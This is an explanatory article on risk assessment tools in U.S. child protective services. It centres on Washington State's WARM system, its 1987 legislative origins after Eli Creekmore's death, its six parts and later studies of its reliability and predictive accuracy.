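# Risk assessment tools in U.S. child protective services, from Washington State's WARM to screening algorithms

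## How abuse reports are handled and how risk tools are judged

Child protective services (CPS) agencies in the U.S. are state or county bodies that receive and investigate allegations of child abuse and neglect. Risk assessment tools are structured instruments, from paper checklists to computer models, that help these agencies decide which allegations to pursue and which families to serve. Each state sets its own definitions of abuse and neglect above a federal minimum and requires certain professionals to report suspected cases to CPS. Several states began exploring formal risk tools in the early 1980s. Two decades later, most child welfare agencies in North America had adopted one, according to the policy paper *Issues in Risk Assessment In Child Protective Services* (Rycus and Hughes, 2003).

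A risk tool can affect different decisions depending on when in a case the agency uses it. A score shown to a hotline worker can affect whether anyone visits the family, while a form that an investigator completes weeks later can affect whether the family gets services.

### From the call to foster care

A case begins with a report, a call or message to CPS alleging that someone has abused or neglected a child. Federal statistics call this a referral and use "report" only for an allegation that the agency has accepted, which makes older studies easy to misread. Agencies received an estimated 4,365,000 reports in the federal fiscal year ending in September 2024, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a blog post analyzing the newest federal data. The total is estimated because a few states do not supply the number of reports they turn away. CWLA's *The Nation's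 Children* (2026), a fact sheet from the Child Welfare League of America, gives a total of 4,087,496 for the reports that states did count.

A hotline or intake worker then screens the report. The worker screens it out if it does not concern abuse or neglect, if it has too little information to act on, or if another agency should handle it. In 2024 agencies screened in a little over two million reports, or 47.1 percent, down from 57.6 percent in 2017. Some states attribute the fall to centralized intake or new screening tools. Child Welfare Monitor, a critic of efforts to shrink CPS, suspects that deliberate policy also contributed. Professionals made 70.9 percent of the reports that agencies accepted in 2023, according to *Child Maltreatment 2023* (2025) by the Children's Bureau, the federal office that gathers the states' data. Most of these professionals were police and other legal personnel,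 school staff or medical staff.

Most accepted reports lead to an investigation, which starts sooner in more urgent cases. The federal *National Study of Child Protective Services Systems and Reform Efforts*, a 2003 review of state policies, found that states generally required a response immediately or within 24 hours for serious cases, and within a limit that ranged from 72 hours to 15 days for lower-risk ones. Some states send low- and moderate-risk reports down a second track, called alternative response, in which a worker assesses what the family needs and makes no finding about whether maltreatment occurred.

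At the end of an investigation, the agency substantiates the report if the evidence meets the state's standard. In 32 of the 51 jurisdictions in the 2003 study, the caseworker decided and a supervisor approved the decision. In most of the others, the two decided together. For 2024, the states counted 532,228 children as victims, or 15.8 percent of the children who received an investigation or alternative response. Another 56.2 percent had an unsubstantiated finding, and 13.9 percent went through alternative response. Most of the rest were children with no allegation about them, such as siblings of the child in the report.

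Whether a family receives services depends only loosely on whether CPS finds that a child was a victim. In 2024, 296,738 victims and 583,698 children not found to be victims received services after the CPS response, according to CWLA. The worker's view of what the family needs, or of what may happen next, evidently has a large influence.

Many states let the police take a child from the home in an emergency, and a judge decides whether the child stays in foster care. In 2023 about 3.1 million children received a CPS response, but only about 145,000 entered foster care in connection with one. Total entries are higher because children also enter care by other routes. The Children's Bureau's *The AFCARS Dashboard*, which draws on the federal foster care data system, lists 175,008 entries in fiscal 2025. Agencies recorded neglect as a circumstance in 55 percent of those entries, a caretaker's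 drug use in 29 percent and physical abuse in 13 percent. A child can have more than one recorded circumstance.

### What happened, what is happening, what may happen

This process involves three judgments, which tools have often mixed up. Substantiation is the decision about whether abuse or neglect occurred. A safety assessment determines whether the child is in immediate danger, in which case the worker needs a plan for that night. A risk assessment estimates how likely it is that someone will maltreat the child, or that CPS will hear of the family again, over the following months or years.

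Whether abuse occurred, whether the child is safe now, and whether the family is likely to be reported again can have different answers. If a mother's boyfriend broke a child's arm and is now in jail, the abuse happened, but the child may be safe for now. An investigator may also find no evidence of neglect and no immediate danger in the home of a young parent who has been the subject of four earlier reports, even though another report is fairly likely.

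State policy has not always kept the three separate. In the 2003 study, seven states let workers substantiate a report because of future risk, while 41 asked only whether the maltreatment had occurred. Rycus and Hughes argue that safety assessment is itself risk assessment, confined to severe harm in the near term, and that most safety forms gather the same facts as an investigation. This seems right conceptually, but the instruments are still not interchangeable, since a tool built to predict new reports over two years can't be used to decide whether a child is safe at home tonight. Rycus and Hughes also doubt that a high risk rating alone, without substantiated maltreatment, could legally justify opening a case against a family's wishes, and this concern applies to every tool built since.

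### Caseworkers without tools

Before formal tools, caseworkers gathered the available information, formed an impression and discussed it with a supervisor. Rycus and Hughes attribute error and bias to the lack of structure in these assessments, and inconsistent practice to limited training. Agencies also relied heavily on whether a report had been substantiated, because it seemed common sense that parents who had recently maltreated a child were likely to do so again.

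By the early 1970s researchers were testing whether caseworkers agreed with one another about foster care. One method is to give many workers the same written cases, so that any difference in the answers must come from the workers. In one such experiment, with five cases, the workers saw the elements of each case in about the same way but disagreed about which children to place. Workers in units set up to prevent placement chose foster care for fewer of the children than those in traditional units did. Disagreement was widest over the case of middling severity, as in several other studies. Written cases leave out the home visit, so the results may not carry over exactly to real decisions, but they suggest that a tool would help most with cases of middling severity.

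It also suggests a limit to what any tool could fix. If workers agree on the facts but differ on the remedy, they may be weighing the protection of children against the preservation of families differently. Scherz (2011), in *Protecting Children, Preserving Families*, argues that the risk tools experts had recommended since the 1980s lacked a clear directive, and that their appearance of technical regularity hid this unresolved conflict of values.

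### Three families of tool

A *consensus-based tool* lists factors that experts associate with maltreatment and leaves the overall rating to the worker. One example is the 37-factor matrix in WARM, Washington State's risk assessment system. An *actuarial tool* produces a score by adding up points for factors, with both the factors and their points drawn from a statistical study of past cases. The risk assessment in Structured Decision Making (SDM), a set of tools for successive CPS decisions, is actuarial. A *predictive risk model* computes a score automatically from government records, as the Allegheny Family Screening Tool does for reports in the county around Pittsburgh.

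Actuarial tools and predictive risk models are less distinct than their names suggest, since both can use the same kind of regression. In practice, a worker fills in an actuarial form and can slant the answers, while a predictive model uses whatever is in the databases.

Rycus and Hughes criticize consensus-based tools. They cite a study of eight risk assessment models in which fewer than half of the 88 measures had been tested empirically before agencies used them. Many scales ran from "a little" to "a lot" with no fixed meaning for the points in between. One rated a minor gas leak in the home as a moderate risk and a severe leak as a high one, although a minor leak can also kill. They conclude that consensus-based tools can help guide the collection of information but should not be used to estimate the likelihood of future harm, which actuarial tools had done better in comparative studies.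 Two of the eight people they thank for contributing to the paper worked at the Children's Research Center, which developed SDM. That is a reason to examine the underlying comparisons as well as the paper's conclusion.

In *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms*, Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2020) examined 50 publications on statistical and machine-learned models in American child welfare. Of these, 28 covered models that predict the risk of future maltreatment, and only 35 of the 50 gave any figures on model performance. Saxena and colleagues object that a fixed set of predictors ignores the context of each case. They also worry that regression models fit typical cases best, while the severe cases that agencies most fear missing are statistical outliers.

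### Measuring accuracy

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 families, 200 will be the subject of a new report within a set period. A tool flags 300 families as high risk, including 120 of those 200. It therefore misses 80 families that will have a new report and flags 180 that will not. The remaining 620 families are not flagged and will not have a new report.

| | New report | No new report | Total |
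|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 620 | 700 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of families with a new report that the tool flagged (120 of 200, or 60 percent). *Specificity* is the share of families without a new report that the tool did not flag (620 of 800, or 77.5 percent). A caseworker looking at a flagged family will want to know what share of flagged families have a new report (120 of 300, or 40 percent). Most flags are therefore false alarms, but a flagged family is still twice as likely to have a new report as a family picked at random.

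The overall share of correct predictions is a poor measure of a risk tool. Here the tool is right in 740 of 1,000 cases, or 74 percent, but a tool that flagged nobody would be right in 80 percent.

When the outcome is rarer, a much smaller share of the tool's flags are correct. If only 20 families in 1,000 have the outcome, a tool with the same sensitivity and specificity flags 12 of them and wrongly flags about 220 others, so only about 5 percent of its flags are correct. This is why a tool that predicts new reports fairly well may be of little use for predicting a child's death.

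Sensitivity and specificity both depend on where the agency sets the cutoff for a flag, but the *AUC* (area under the curve) removes that dependence. The AUC is the chance that the tool gives a randomly chosen family with a new report a higher score than a randomly chosen family without one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect ranking yields 1. In the example, there are 200 × 800 = 160,000 such pairs of families. The flag ranks 120 × 620 = 74,400 of them correctly and ties on 71,200, which gives (74,400 + 35,600) / 160,000, or about 0.69. A tool with a finer scale than yes or no could have a higher AUC. Because the AUC measures only ranking, two tools with the same AUC can produce very different numbers of false alarms at the cutoff an agency uses.

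All of this concerns validity, whether high-risk families really do fare worse than low-risk ones. Reliability is a separate matter: whether two workers who rate the same family reach the same answer. Raw agreement flatters a tool, because two people who rate most families "low" will often agree by luck. *Kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

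Suppose two workers each rate 30 of the same 100 families as high risk, and their ratings match for 80 of the 100. By chance alone, their ratings would match for 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 58 percent, of families. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Two workers can agree perfectly and both be wrong, so a high kappa does not make a tool valid.

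### The trouble with stand-in outcomes

In the table above, a new report implicitly counts as harm. No agency observes harm directly, so researchers test tools against events the system records, and each of these events depends on someone's decision.

A new report requires someone to notice something and call. Changes in the law can also change the number of reports, even if parents behave the same. In Texas, reports fell from 249,283 to 233,112 in the year after a ban on anonymous reports took effect. Some of the 180 "false alarms" may be families in which a child came to harm and nobody called, and the 120 "hits" may include families with a hostile neighbor.

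Substantiation varies with policy even more than reporting does, though it looks like the stricter measure. New Jersey counted 1.2 victims per 1,000 children in 2024 and Maine counted 15.4, but abuse itself is very unlikely to be more than ten times as common in Maine. States differ in their definitions, in the evidence they require and in how many families they send to alternative response, where no finding is possible. Child Welfare Monitor also cites studies in which an initial report predicted later reports and children's development almost as well as a substantiated one did. If that is right, researchers who count only substantiated reports lose many cases and gain little accuracy.

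Judging a tool by whether it predicts removal is circular, because the agency that uses the tool also helps decide which children are removed. If workers remove a child partly because of a high score, the removal counts as a correct prediction. Services can distort the result in the opposite direction. If a flagged family gets effective help and has no further reports, the case is counted as a false positive.

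Deaths are the least disputed measure of harm, but they are very rare. States counted 1,773 for 2024, and even that count depends on record-keeping. Five states accounted for the entire drop from the year before, and all five acknowledged changes or errors in how they had counted.

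## How Washington State built WARM and where it entered decisions

Washington's effort to reform CPS began before the death that made it a political issue. Under the 1984 state manual, any report alleging abuse or neglect, or the risk of it, was cause for an investigation (Washington DCYF, 1984). Late in 1985 the Department of Social and Health Services, which then ran CPS, completed an internal review with numerous suggestions. Nobody acted on it at first because the department's administration was changing and the review was poorly timed for the 1986 legislative session, according to the Washington State Legislature's *HB 586* (1987), a staff report on the bill that followed.

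### The killing of Eli Creekmore

In September 1986 Darren Creekmore of Everett, a city north of Seattle, kicked his son Eli in the abdomen and ruptured the boy's intestine. Eli died within hours. Davis's 1987 television documentary, *The Unquiet Death of Eli Creekmore*, traces the agency's dealings with the family over the nine months before Eli's death.

Eli's grandmother called CPS in December 1985. A doctor found bruises of different ages, and the agency placed Eli in foster care. It then sent him home because Creekmore denied the abuse and there were no witnesses. Counselors from Homebuilders, an intensive program for keeping families together, visited daily for four weeks and recommended that the family stay together. A month later, the couple who ran Eli's day care began noticing new bruises, and they called CPS at least 15 times. In May, Creekmore admitted hitting Eli with a ruler.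 He moved out at the agency's request but returned within a few weeks.

On Eli's third birthday that summer, relatives found him badly beaten. The same doctor treated him and wrote in a police report that Eli had a significant chance of suffering a disabling injury or dying if he went home. CPS returned him on condition that his parents undergo a psychological evaluation, which nobody completed. He died about two months later.

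Accounts of the case differ on basic facts. *Fixing Child Protective Services* (Wilson, 1989), an article on the state's response, describes Eli as a four-year-old abused by his stepfather. But the documentary and The Seattle Times' *Kids Dying Under State Watch* (1996) both describe him as a three-year-old killed by his father, and his birthday two months earlier confirms that he was three. A jury convicted Creekmore of second-degree murder. His sentence was 60 years (720 months), according to an opinion by Judge Webster on Creekmore's appeal.

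CPS had accepted reports about Eli, investigated them and twice put him in foster care, so screening had not failed. Its staff misjudged what would happen if he went home. They believed that his father was repentant, and they discounted his grandmother's warnings partly because they thought she disliked her son-in-law. A tool for sorting incoming calls would not have helped Eli much, but one that made an investigator set out the evidence about a family in one place might have.

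### Two laws in 1987

CPS staff told the legislature at hearings that they were confused about its priorities. State law required them both to protect children and to make every reasonable effort to keep families together. Lawmakers were also hearing from Save Our Family Ties, a parents' organization that wanted to narrow the agency's powers. The governor appointed a task force, whose recommendations led to a new law. Under that law, as summarized in the Washington State Legislature's *2SSB 5659* (1987), a child's right to nurture and safety prevailed over parents' legal rights when the two conflicted. If a doctor reported serious abuse, the department had to go to court or obtain a second medical opinion that contradicted the first.

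These provisions dealt directly with what had gone wrong in Everett, while the risk assessment tool dealt more with workload. A Seattle caseworker in the documentary was supposed to investigate nearly 40 cases at a time. CPS asked for 272 more caseworkers over two years, which would cost $14 million. The legislature gave it $5 million, which the agency estimated would pay for about 40 caseworkers.

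A separate group of House members and professionals, including police, doctors and academics, recommended more staff and better training, and wanted the department to implement "the risk assessment tool for case prioritization and screening." The tool already existed in some form, since the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill No. 586* (1987), introduced on February 4, refers to one the department had developed internally. The bill would have put the tool into use statewide immediately, with $2 million to pay for it. It also called for community help for people "screened out by use of the risk assessment tool," so its sponsors evidently expected CPS to use the tool to decide which reports to turn away.

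The plan became more cautious within weeks. At a committee hearing, critics of the bill asked for a pilot. The Washington State Legislature's *Substitute House Bill No. 586* (1987), dated February 20, allowed statewide use only after pilots had shown the tool to be valid and reliable. It also provided for every office to adopt a "sufficiency screening model" within a year. The screening model was therefore already partly separate from the risk tool, although the substitute still referred to people the tool would screen out.

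A later House version, which passed 96 to 0, called for four pilot offices and a report by December 1988. The Senate replaced the pilot offices and report with a wider children's services project at Kent, Spokane and Chehalis, and passed the amended bill 48 to 0. The House accepted the amendments 95 to 0, according to the Washington State Legislature's report *2SHB 586* (1987), which describes the tool's purpose as prioritizing cases.

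The enacted text, chapter 503 in the Washington State Legislature's *Washington Laws, 1987* (1987), required the department to "use a risk assessment tool when investigating child abuse and neglect referrals." The pilot would run from January 1, 1988, to December 31, 1989, and the requirement applied only within the funds available. The companion law described the same three-site pilot as a way to assess what services children needed. Legislative documents from that single session thus gave the tool four purposes: screening, prioritizing, investigating and planning services. The early bills support reading WARM as a screening tool, but the enacted wording does not.

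The final text no longer made statewide use depend on proof that the tool was valid and reliable. It did provide for an independent agency to compare the pilot sites with similar areas, but the governor vetoed that section. The governor explained that the evaluation involved a new joint legislative committee, which the governor had also vetoed because it duplicated a planned Commission on Children. The department still had to collect data on outcomes, but no one outside the department was required to evaluate them.

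### From pilot to statewide system

Sources give different dates for WARM's adoption. English and Marshall (2001) give 1987 in *Decision-Making in Child Protective Services*, a guide to data they collected as researchers in the state's own department. The law, however, provided only for a pilot that began in 1988. Both dates can be right if the state committed to WARM in 1987 and local offices began using it later.

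Wilson's 1989 account supports this reading. The department had decided to implement a comprehensive system with a new intake form, standard screening guidelines and a risk assessment tool, but had not fully put it into practice. Wilson blames a shortage of money and a lack of commitment among middle managers and line supervisors. The supervisors' commitment was important because they reviewed the cases, and the form would change little if they did not use it.

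Wilson nevertheless credited the new guidelines with greatly increasing the number of questionable reports that CPS screened out, and the risk tool with giving staff and outside professionals a common language for discussing cases.

The system's name adds to the confusion. English and Marshall call it the Washington Risk Assessment Model but abbreviate it as WARM, although the initials spell WRAM, which some other authors use. The National Data Archive on Child Abuse and Neglect, which distributes the state's research data, uses "Washington Assessment of Risk Matrix" in the guide to another study. *Promise and Reality of Risk Assessment* (English, 1996) calls it the Washington Risk Model. The versions with "matrix" are the most misleading because the matrix was only one of the system's six parts, so a statement that is true of WARM as a whole, such as that it governed intake, can be false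 of the matrix.

### The screening rule

English and Marshall describe the system as it worked in the mid-1990s. An invented case shows how it handled a report. Early in 1995, a teacher calls CPS about a six-year-old boy who said his mother went out drinking on Saturday and left him alone overnight with his baby sister. The teacher has seen no injuries. CPS has one earlier report about the family, which it did not substantiate.

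The first part of WARM was a check on whether the report was sufficient for CPS to act. The intake worker considered four criteria:

- (a) There is enough information to locate the child.
- (b) The alleged abuser is a parent, a caregiver or someone acting as a parent, or else a parent negligently failed to protect the child.
- (c) The caller makes a specific allegation that meets the state's legal or policy definitions of abuse or neglect.
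- (d) The information indicates a risk of imminent harm.

CPS accepted a report if it met (a), (b) and at least one of (c) and (d). Otherwise the worker recorded it as "information only" or as a "third-party" report, and CPS did not investigate.

The teacher's report passes because the school has the family's address, the allegation concerns the boy's mother, and the claim that she left two small children alone overnight is a specific allegation of neglect. If the teacher had said only that the boy seemed tired and sad, the report would have failed (c) and (d). If a neighbor had hit the boy and his mother could not have prevented it, the report would have failed (b).

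Criterion (d) let CPS act before anyone had harmed the child. For example, a hospital might call because a newborn is about to go home with a father who seriously injured an earlier baby. Nobody alleges that he has done anything to this child, but a worker could reasonably see a risk of imminent harm. The new rule set a higher bar than the 1984 manual, which required only an alleged risk of abuse or neglect.

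The rule used no points and no rating of the family, but it left room for judgment, since two workers could disagree about whether an allegation was specific or a danger imminent.

### The risk tag and the standard of investigation

Next, the intake worker gave each accepted report a risk tag on a scale from 0 (no risk) to 5 (high risk). Tags of 1 and 2 stood for low and moderately low risk, and tags of 3 and 4 for moderate and moderately high risk. The worker had only what the caller said, what other people who knew the family could add, and any earlier CPS records. The tag reflected the severity and duration of the alleged maltreatment, the child's vulnerability, the alleged abuser's access to the child, and anything else known at intake. English and Marshall list these considerations but give no weights.

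In the teacher's report, nobody is hurt and the family has little history with CPS, which suggests lower risk. But one of the children is a baby, and the mother has constant access to both children, which suggests higher risk. One intake worker might choose 2 and another 3 without either breaking a rule.

The difference mattered because of the third part, the standard of investigation. A tag of 3, 4 or 5 required a high-standard investigation, in which the investigator reviewed the family's history with CPS, contacted other people who knew the family, interviewed the child and the caretaker face to face, and arranged any further assessments needed to establish what had happened. The investigator then had to make a finding.

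Since 1993, a tag of 1 or 2 had allowed a low-standard investigation. The worker looked at past CPS involvement and spoke to people such as a teacher or doctor to decide whether to go further. The worker did not have to see the child or the parents, and made no finding about maltreatment. The agency could instead send the family to community services. A tag of 0 required no investigation.

If the teacher's report gets a 3, an investigator will meet the boy and his mother, but with a 2 the case may end after a few phone calls. The step from 2 to 3 changed what CPS had to do more than any other on the 1-to-5 scale, and the worker chose between them with less information about the family than anyone handling the case later would have.

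Formally, then, Washington used a checklist to decide whether to screen a report in, and the risk tag came afterward. From 1993 on, the tag also served partly as a screen in practice, because it could determine whether anyone from CPS visited the home. This is the strongest argument for describing WARM as a screening tool. But the tag was one worker's quick overall judgment and did not use the 37 factors for which WARM is best known. A later rule in the Washington Administrative Code, *WAC 110-30-0070*, also sorts reports by risk. It requires an in-person response to reports at moderate to high risk and lets CPS refer those at low to moderately low risk to an alternative response.

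### The 37-item matrix

Suppose the intake worker chose 3. The comprehensive assessment, the fourth part of WARM, then begins. The investigator talks to the boy at school, visits his mother at home and rates the family on the matrix, which had 37 items in seven domains.

| Domain | Items |
|---|---|
| Child characteristics (5) | Age; physical, mental or social development; behavior; ability to protect self; fear of caretaker or home |
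| Severity of abuse or neglect (9) | Dangerous acts; physical injury; emotional harm; medical and dental care; basic needs; supervision; hazards in the home; sexual abuse or exploitation; other exploitation |
| Chronicity (1) | Frequency of abuse or neglect |
| Caretaker characteristics (11) | Victimization of other children; mental, physical or emotional impairment; sexual arousal by children; substance abuse; domestic violence and assault; abuse or neglect in own childhood; parenting skills; nurturance; recognition of the problem; protection of the child by a non-abusive caretaker; cooperation with agency |
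| Caretaker's relationship with the child (6) | Response to misbehavior; attachment; child's role in the family; pressure on the child to recant; personal boundaries; response to disclosure of abuse |
| Social and economic factors (4) | Stress; employment; social support; economic resources |
| Perpetrator access (1) | Alleged abuser's access to the child |

The selection reflects an ecological model of maltreatment, in which characteristics of the child, the caretaker and their surroundings all affect how likely maltreatment is. According to English, the state drew on existing research and features of other risk assessment models to build its own. WARM was therefore consensus-based rather than actuarial.

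The investigator rated each item from 0 to 5. A reference sheet gave definitions for most items at 0, 1, 3 and 5, with the zero column describing a family's strengths. The ratings of 2 and 4 had only the labels "moderately low" and "moderately high." The investigator could also mark an item as not applicable or record that there was too little information to rate it. These are the definitions for three of the items, slightly shortened:

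| Item | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation with agency | Receptive to the social worker's intervention | Accepts intervention and cooperates intermittently | Accepts intervention but does not cooperate | Extremely hostile to the agency's contact or involvement with the family |
| Substance abuse | Does not abuse alcohol or drugs and does not sell drugs | Past problem but no current one | Reduced effectiveness because of substance abuse or addiction | Substantial incapacity because of substance abuse or addiction |
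| Economic resources | Enough to meet basic needs | Usually adequate for basic needs | Inadequate for basic needs | Grossly inadequate for basic needs |

These definitions improved on the undefined scales that Rycus and Hughes criticize. Two investigators using the sheet should at least agree that a mother who stopped drinking years ago gets a 1. Other definitions require more judgment, such as whether a parent has "significant gaps" in knowledge or skills, which get a 3 for parenting, or "gross deficits", which get a 5. For sexual arousal by children, the sheet had a single description for all risk levels above zero, so the investigator had nothing to separate a 1 from a 5.

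The cooperation item has a different problem, since it rates the parent's attitude to CPS rather than the treatment of the child. Hostility may mean that a parent is hiding something or will refuse help, which is a fair reason to include the item. But a parent who has done nothing wrong may be furious at an investigator, especially after an earlier bad experience, and would receive a 5. The item could also understate risk. Darren Creekmore seemed cooperative and remorseful to the people handling his case, and would probably have earned a low rating. A parent who accepted responsibility would also score 0 on recognition of the problem, so a convincing apology could lower the apparent risk on that item too.

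The economic items may have been unfair to poor families. An unemployed caretaker with no prospect of work received a 5 for employment, however well the children were doing. Poverty can make neglect more likely, and the matrix was meant to capture risk in general, but an investigator who gave these items much weight could rate a family as dangerous partly because it was poor.

In the invented case, the investigator rates supervision at 5 because the mother admits leaving the children alone. Her drinking gets a 3, and her cooperation also gets a 3 because she lets the investigator in but then misses two appointments. Her income usually covers the family's needs and her sister lives nearby, so economic resources and social support each get a 1. The boy has no injuries and is attached to his mother, so several other items get a 0.

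### The summary assessment

The fifth part was a summary with an overall risk level, a finding and a plan for the case. The investigator set the overall level, which again ran from 0 to 5, by considering how likely future abuse or neglect was and how serious it would probably be. WARM had no formula for calculating this level from the matrix's 37 ratings, and one aim of English and Marshall's research was to find out how much the different factors contributed to it.

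This allowed an investigator to respond to a danger that an average would hide. Most of the mother's ratings are 0 or 1, but a baby could die if she goes out drinking again, so the investigator gives the family a 4. A colleague could instead treat the Saturday night as an isolated lapse and give the family a 2. Researchers later tested whether workers used this discretion consistently and whether their ratings predicted anything.

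The investigator also classified the report as founded, unfounded or inconclusive. WARM's stated aim was to shift attention from proving past maltreatment to judging the likelihood of future maltreatment, and the definition of a founded report reflected this. An investigator could classify a report as founded if there was reasonable cause to believe the allegations, but also if there was enough evidence that the child was in danger of future maltreatment. The 2003 national study found the same mixture of past events and future danger in the policies of seven states.

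In this case the mother admits what happened, so the report is founded. Because the overall risk is 4, the investigator wants to keep the case open and get the mother into treatment for her drinking.

### The 90-day rule

The sixth part, which English and Marshall elsewhere call "case planning guidelines," limited what the investigator could do about the risk. CPS had 90 days to complete an investigation. After that, services could continue only if the family signed a voluntary agreement or a court intervened. If the family refused and the evidence was too weak for court, CPS had to close the case, whatever the level of risk.

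The mother says it will not happen again and declines treatment. Her children are healthy, her sister has promised to help, and the department concludes it cannot persuade a judge to intervene. The department closes the case with an overall risk rating of 4. If another teacher calls next year, the intake worker who assigns the new risk tag will have the founded report and the earlier risk rating on file.

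The rule partly addressed Rycus and Hughes's legal concern about acting on a risk rating alone. It also meant the matrix had less power than one might expect from its length. A high rating could support an offer of services or a court petition, but it could not replace the family's consent or the evidence a judge would want.

### A year of reports, 1994–95

English and Marshall studied the reports that Washington's 43 local CPS offices received between July 1, 1994, and June 30, 1995. The records show how many cases reached each stage.

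| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Calls to CPS | 73,298 |
| Reports accepted for investigation | 41,652 |
| Reports with a summary assessment completed by September 30, 1995, after removal of duplicates | 20,053 |
| Reports in the main research sample | 12,978 |
| Reports in that sample with a complete matrix | 2,011 |

CPS accepted 57 percent of the calls, close to the national share in 2017. It turned away the other 31,646 before anyone could have filled in a matrix for them. A matrix from an earlier investigation might have indirectly influenced the decision if an intake worker looked up the family's history.

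Even among accepted reports, fewer than half have a summary assessment in the data. Some reports were duplicates, and some investigations were probably unfinished at the cutoff date. Low-standard investigations did not require a summary. In other cases, the investigator should have completed one but did not.

English and Marshall then removed 2,196 reports that had taken more than 240 days to complete, lacked all or most of the matrix ratings, or had no overall risk level. The cases without an overall level came disproportionately from large metropolitan offices, had higher initial risk tags on average, and were more likely to stay open for services. Some of the cases that most needed a careful assessment therefore had the least complete forms. The researchers made their remaining cuts for other reasons, such as keeping only reports of a single type of abuse.

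Of the 12,978 remaining reports, 2,011, or 15 percent, had a usable rating for every item in the matrix. In the other 10,967, the investigator had left at least one item blank or marked it as having insufficient information. Some of these gaps may have been reasonable, since it is hard to learn in 90 days whether a mother was neglected as a child, and a blank is better than a guess. But all 10,967 reports had an overall risk level, so investigators regularly made that judgment without completing the matrix that was supposed to inform it.

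## Tests of WARM's consistency and accuracy

WARM left a family's overall risk level to the investigator, so its value depended on whether different investigators would rate the same family alike and whether the families they rated high fared worse. State officials did not know either when the pilot began in 1988, and the governor had vetoed an outside evaluation.

In 1990, just after the pilot ended, Wald and Woolverton published a critique of the new tools, "Risk Assessment: The Emperor's New Clothes?", in the journal *Child Welfare*. According to Rycus and Hughes, Wald and Woolverton accepted that risk assessment could improve casework, but described a wide range of conceptual and methodological problems and warned that the tools still needed considerable development. Agencies were adopting the tools anyway. The main tests of WARM came over the following decade, when Washington's investigators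 were already using it.

### Two expert checklists on one curve

In 1995 Camasso and Jagannathan compared the Washington and Illinois tools using a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a method that suits tools with several levels. WARM's overall rating ran from 0 to 5, so an agency could flag only the families rated 5, those rated 4 and above, or those above any lower cutoff down to 1. Each cutoff correctly flags some share of the families that will have a new report and wrongly flags some share of those that will not. The curve plots one share against the other for every cutoff, and the area under it is called the AUC. Both tools were consensus-based, so the comparison could not test whether a statistical tool would do better than either.

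Camasso and Jagannathan (2000), in *Modeling the reliability and predictive validity of risk assessment*, took up consistency as well as prediction. Consistency is hard to measure when the families themselves can change. If a family gets a 4 in the spring and a 2 in the fall, the family may have improved, or one of the ratings may have been careless. A third rating helps to tell these apart. Real change makes ratings drift apart over time, so the first and third ratings resemble each other less than neighboring ones do. Carelessness weakens all three relationships equally. Under simple assumptions,

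reliability = (r₁₂ × r₂₃) / r₁₃

where r₁₂ is the correlation between the first and second ratings, and so on. If all three correlations are 0.6, reliability is 0.6, and 40 percent of the variation in ratings is noise. If r₁₃ is only 0.36, reliability is 1, and the families themselves have changed.

Measuring how well a tool predicts new reports takes a large sample. In a study of 240 families, a quarter of which had a new report, an AUC of 0.65 would have a margin of error of about 0.08, so the tool's true accuracy could be anywhere from barely better than guessing to fairly good. In *Decision Making in Child Protective Services: A Risky Business?* (2013), Camasso and Jagannathan wrote that problems of reliability and validity continued to plague CPS risk assessment, and they recommended ROC curves as one way to improve it.

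### Twelve readers and 80 case files

The missing comparison with a statistical tool came from Christopher Baird, Dennis Wagner and colleagues at the Children's Research Center, with a federal grant. They compared three tools:

- WARM
- the California Family Assessment Factor Analysis, often called the Fresno instrument, a 23-item consensus-based tool adapted from the Illinois one
- Michigan's actuarial tool, which adds up points on separate scales for neglect and abuse

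*Comparative Study of the Use and Effectiveness of Different Risk Assessment Models* (2002), the National Data Archive on Child Abuse and Neglect's guide to the study's data, describes how the first part of the study tested consistency. The researchers chose 20 completed investigations from each of four places: Alameda County in California, Dade County in Florida, Jackson County in Missouri, and a group of four Michigan counties. They removed identifying details from the files and had 12 people, three from each place, read them. The readers averaged nearly ten years' experience in social services, but none had used any of the tools before. Each spent three days learning one tool. Every file received four independent ratings on each tool.

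A tool with fewer levels gives readers fewer ways to disagree, so the researchers reduced the levels in all three tools to low, moderate and high. For WARM, they merged levels 0 and 1, 2 and 3, and 4 and 5. The results appear in *Preventing Delinquency Through Improved Child Protection Services* (2001), a bulletin from the Justice Department's juvenile justice office (OJJDP) that Baird co-wrote.

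| | Michigan | WARM | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases where at least three of four readers agreed | 85% | 51% | 45% |
| Cases where all four agreed | 58% | 39% | 29% |
| Kappa | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The researchers considered agreement on a case acceptable if at least three of the four readers chose the same level. If the readers had picked one of three levels at random, that would have happened in a third of the cases. WARM's 51 percent is better, but not by a wide margin. Readers who lean toward one level also agree by chance more often, which probably explains why WARM's raw agreement was higher than California's but its kappa was not. By a rule of thumb in the OJJDP bulletin, a kappa below 0.3 is very weak and one above 0.5 or 0.6 is acceptable.

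Baird (1997), in *Child Abuse and Neglect*, had already reported that the consistency of the Washington and California tools was well below adequate, and suggested improvements. Readers did not come close to complete agreement on any of the three tools, a point Baird, Wagner and colleagues (2001) also stress in *Risk Assessment in Child Protective Services*.

Part of WARM's problems probably came from how raters combined 37 ratings into one. There was no formula, but Washington's guide set the baseline at the highest rating among the items on severity and chronicity. The rater then weighed the family's other risks against its strengths. The final level could not be lower than the baseline if the risks outweighed the strengths, or higher than the baseline if the strengths outweighed the risks.

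The mother who left her son and baby daughter alone overnight has a supervision rating of 5, so her baseline is 5. A reader who thinks her other risks outweigh her strengths has to rate the family 5, while one who thinks the opposite may choose any level from 0 to 5. Two people could therefore agree on all 37 items and still place her at opposite ends of the scale. The guide added to this freedom by encouraging experienced staff to give special weight to combinations of factors that often occur together.

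The comparison also favored the Michigan tool somewhat. The researchers removed the point values from its form, and its readers recorded facts about the family without working out a risk level. The WARM and California readers had to make an overall judgment, on which people tend to disagree. The test was still legitimate, because this difference is partly what defines an actuarial tool. But a Michigan caseworker sees the points and adds them up, and one who already wants to open a case can adjust an answer or two to raise the score. The 85 percent is therefore best read as what the tool could achieve when its users did not know the scores.

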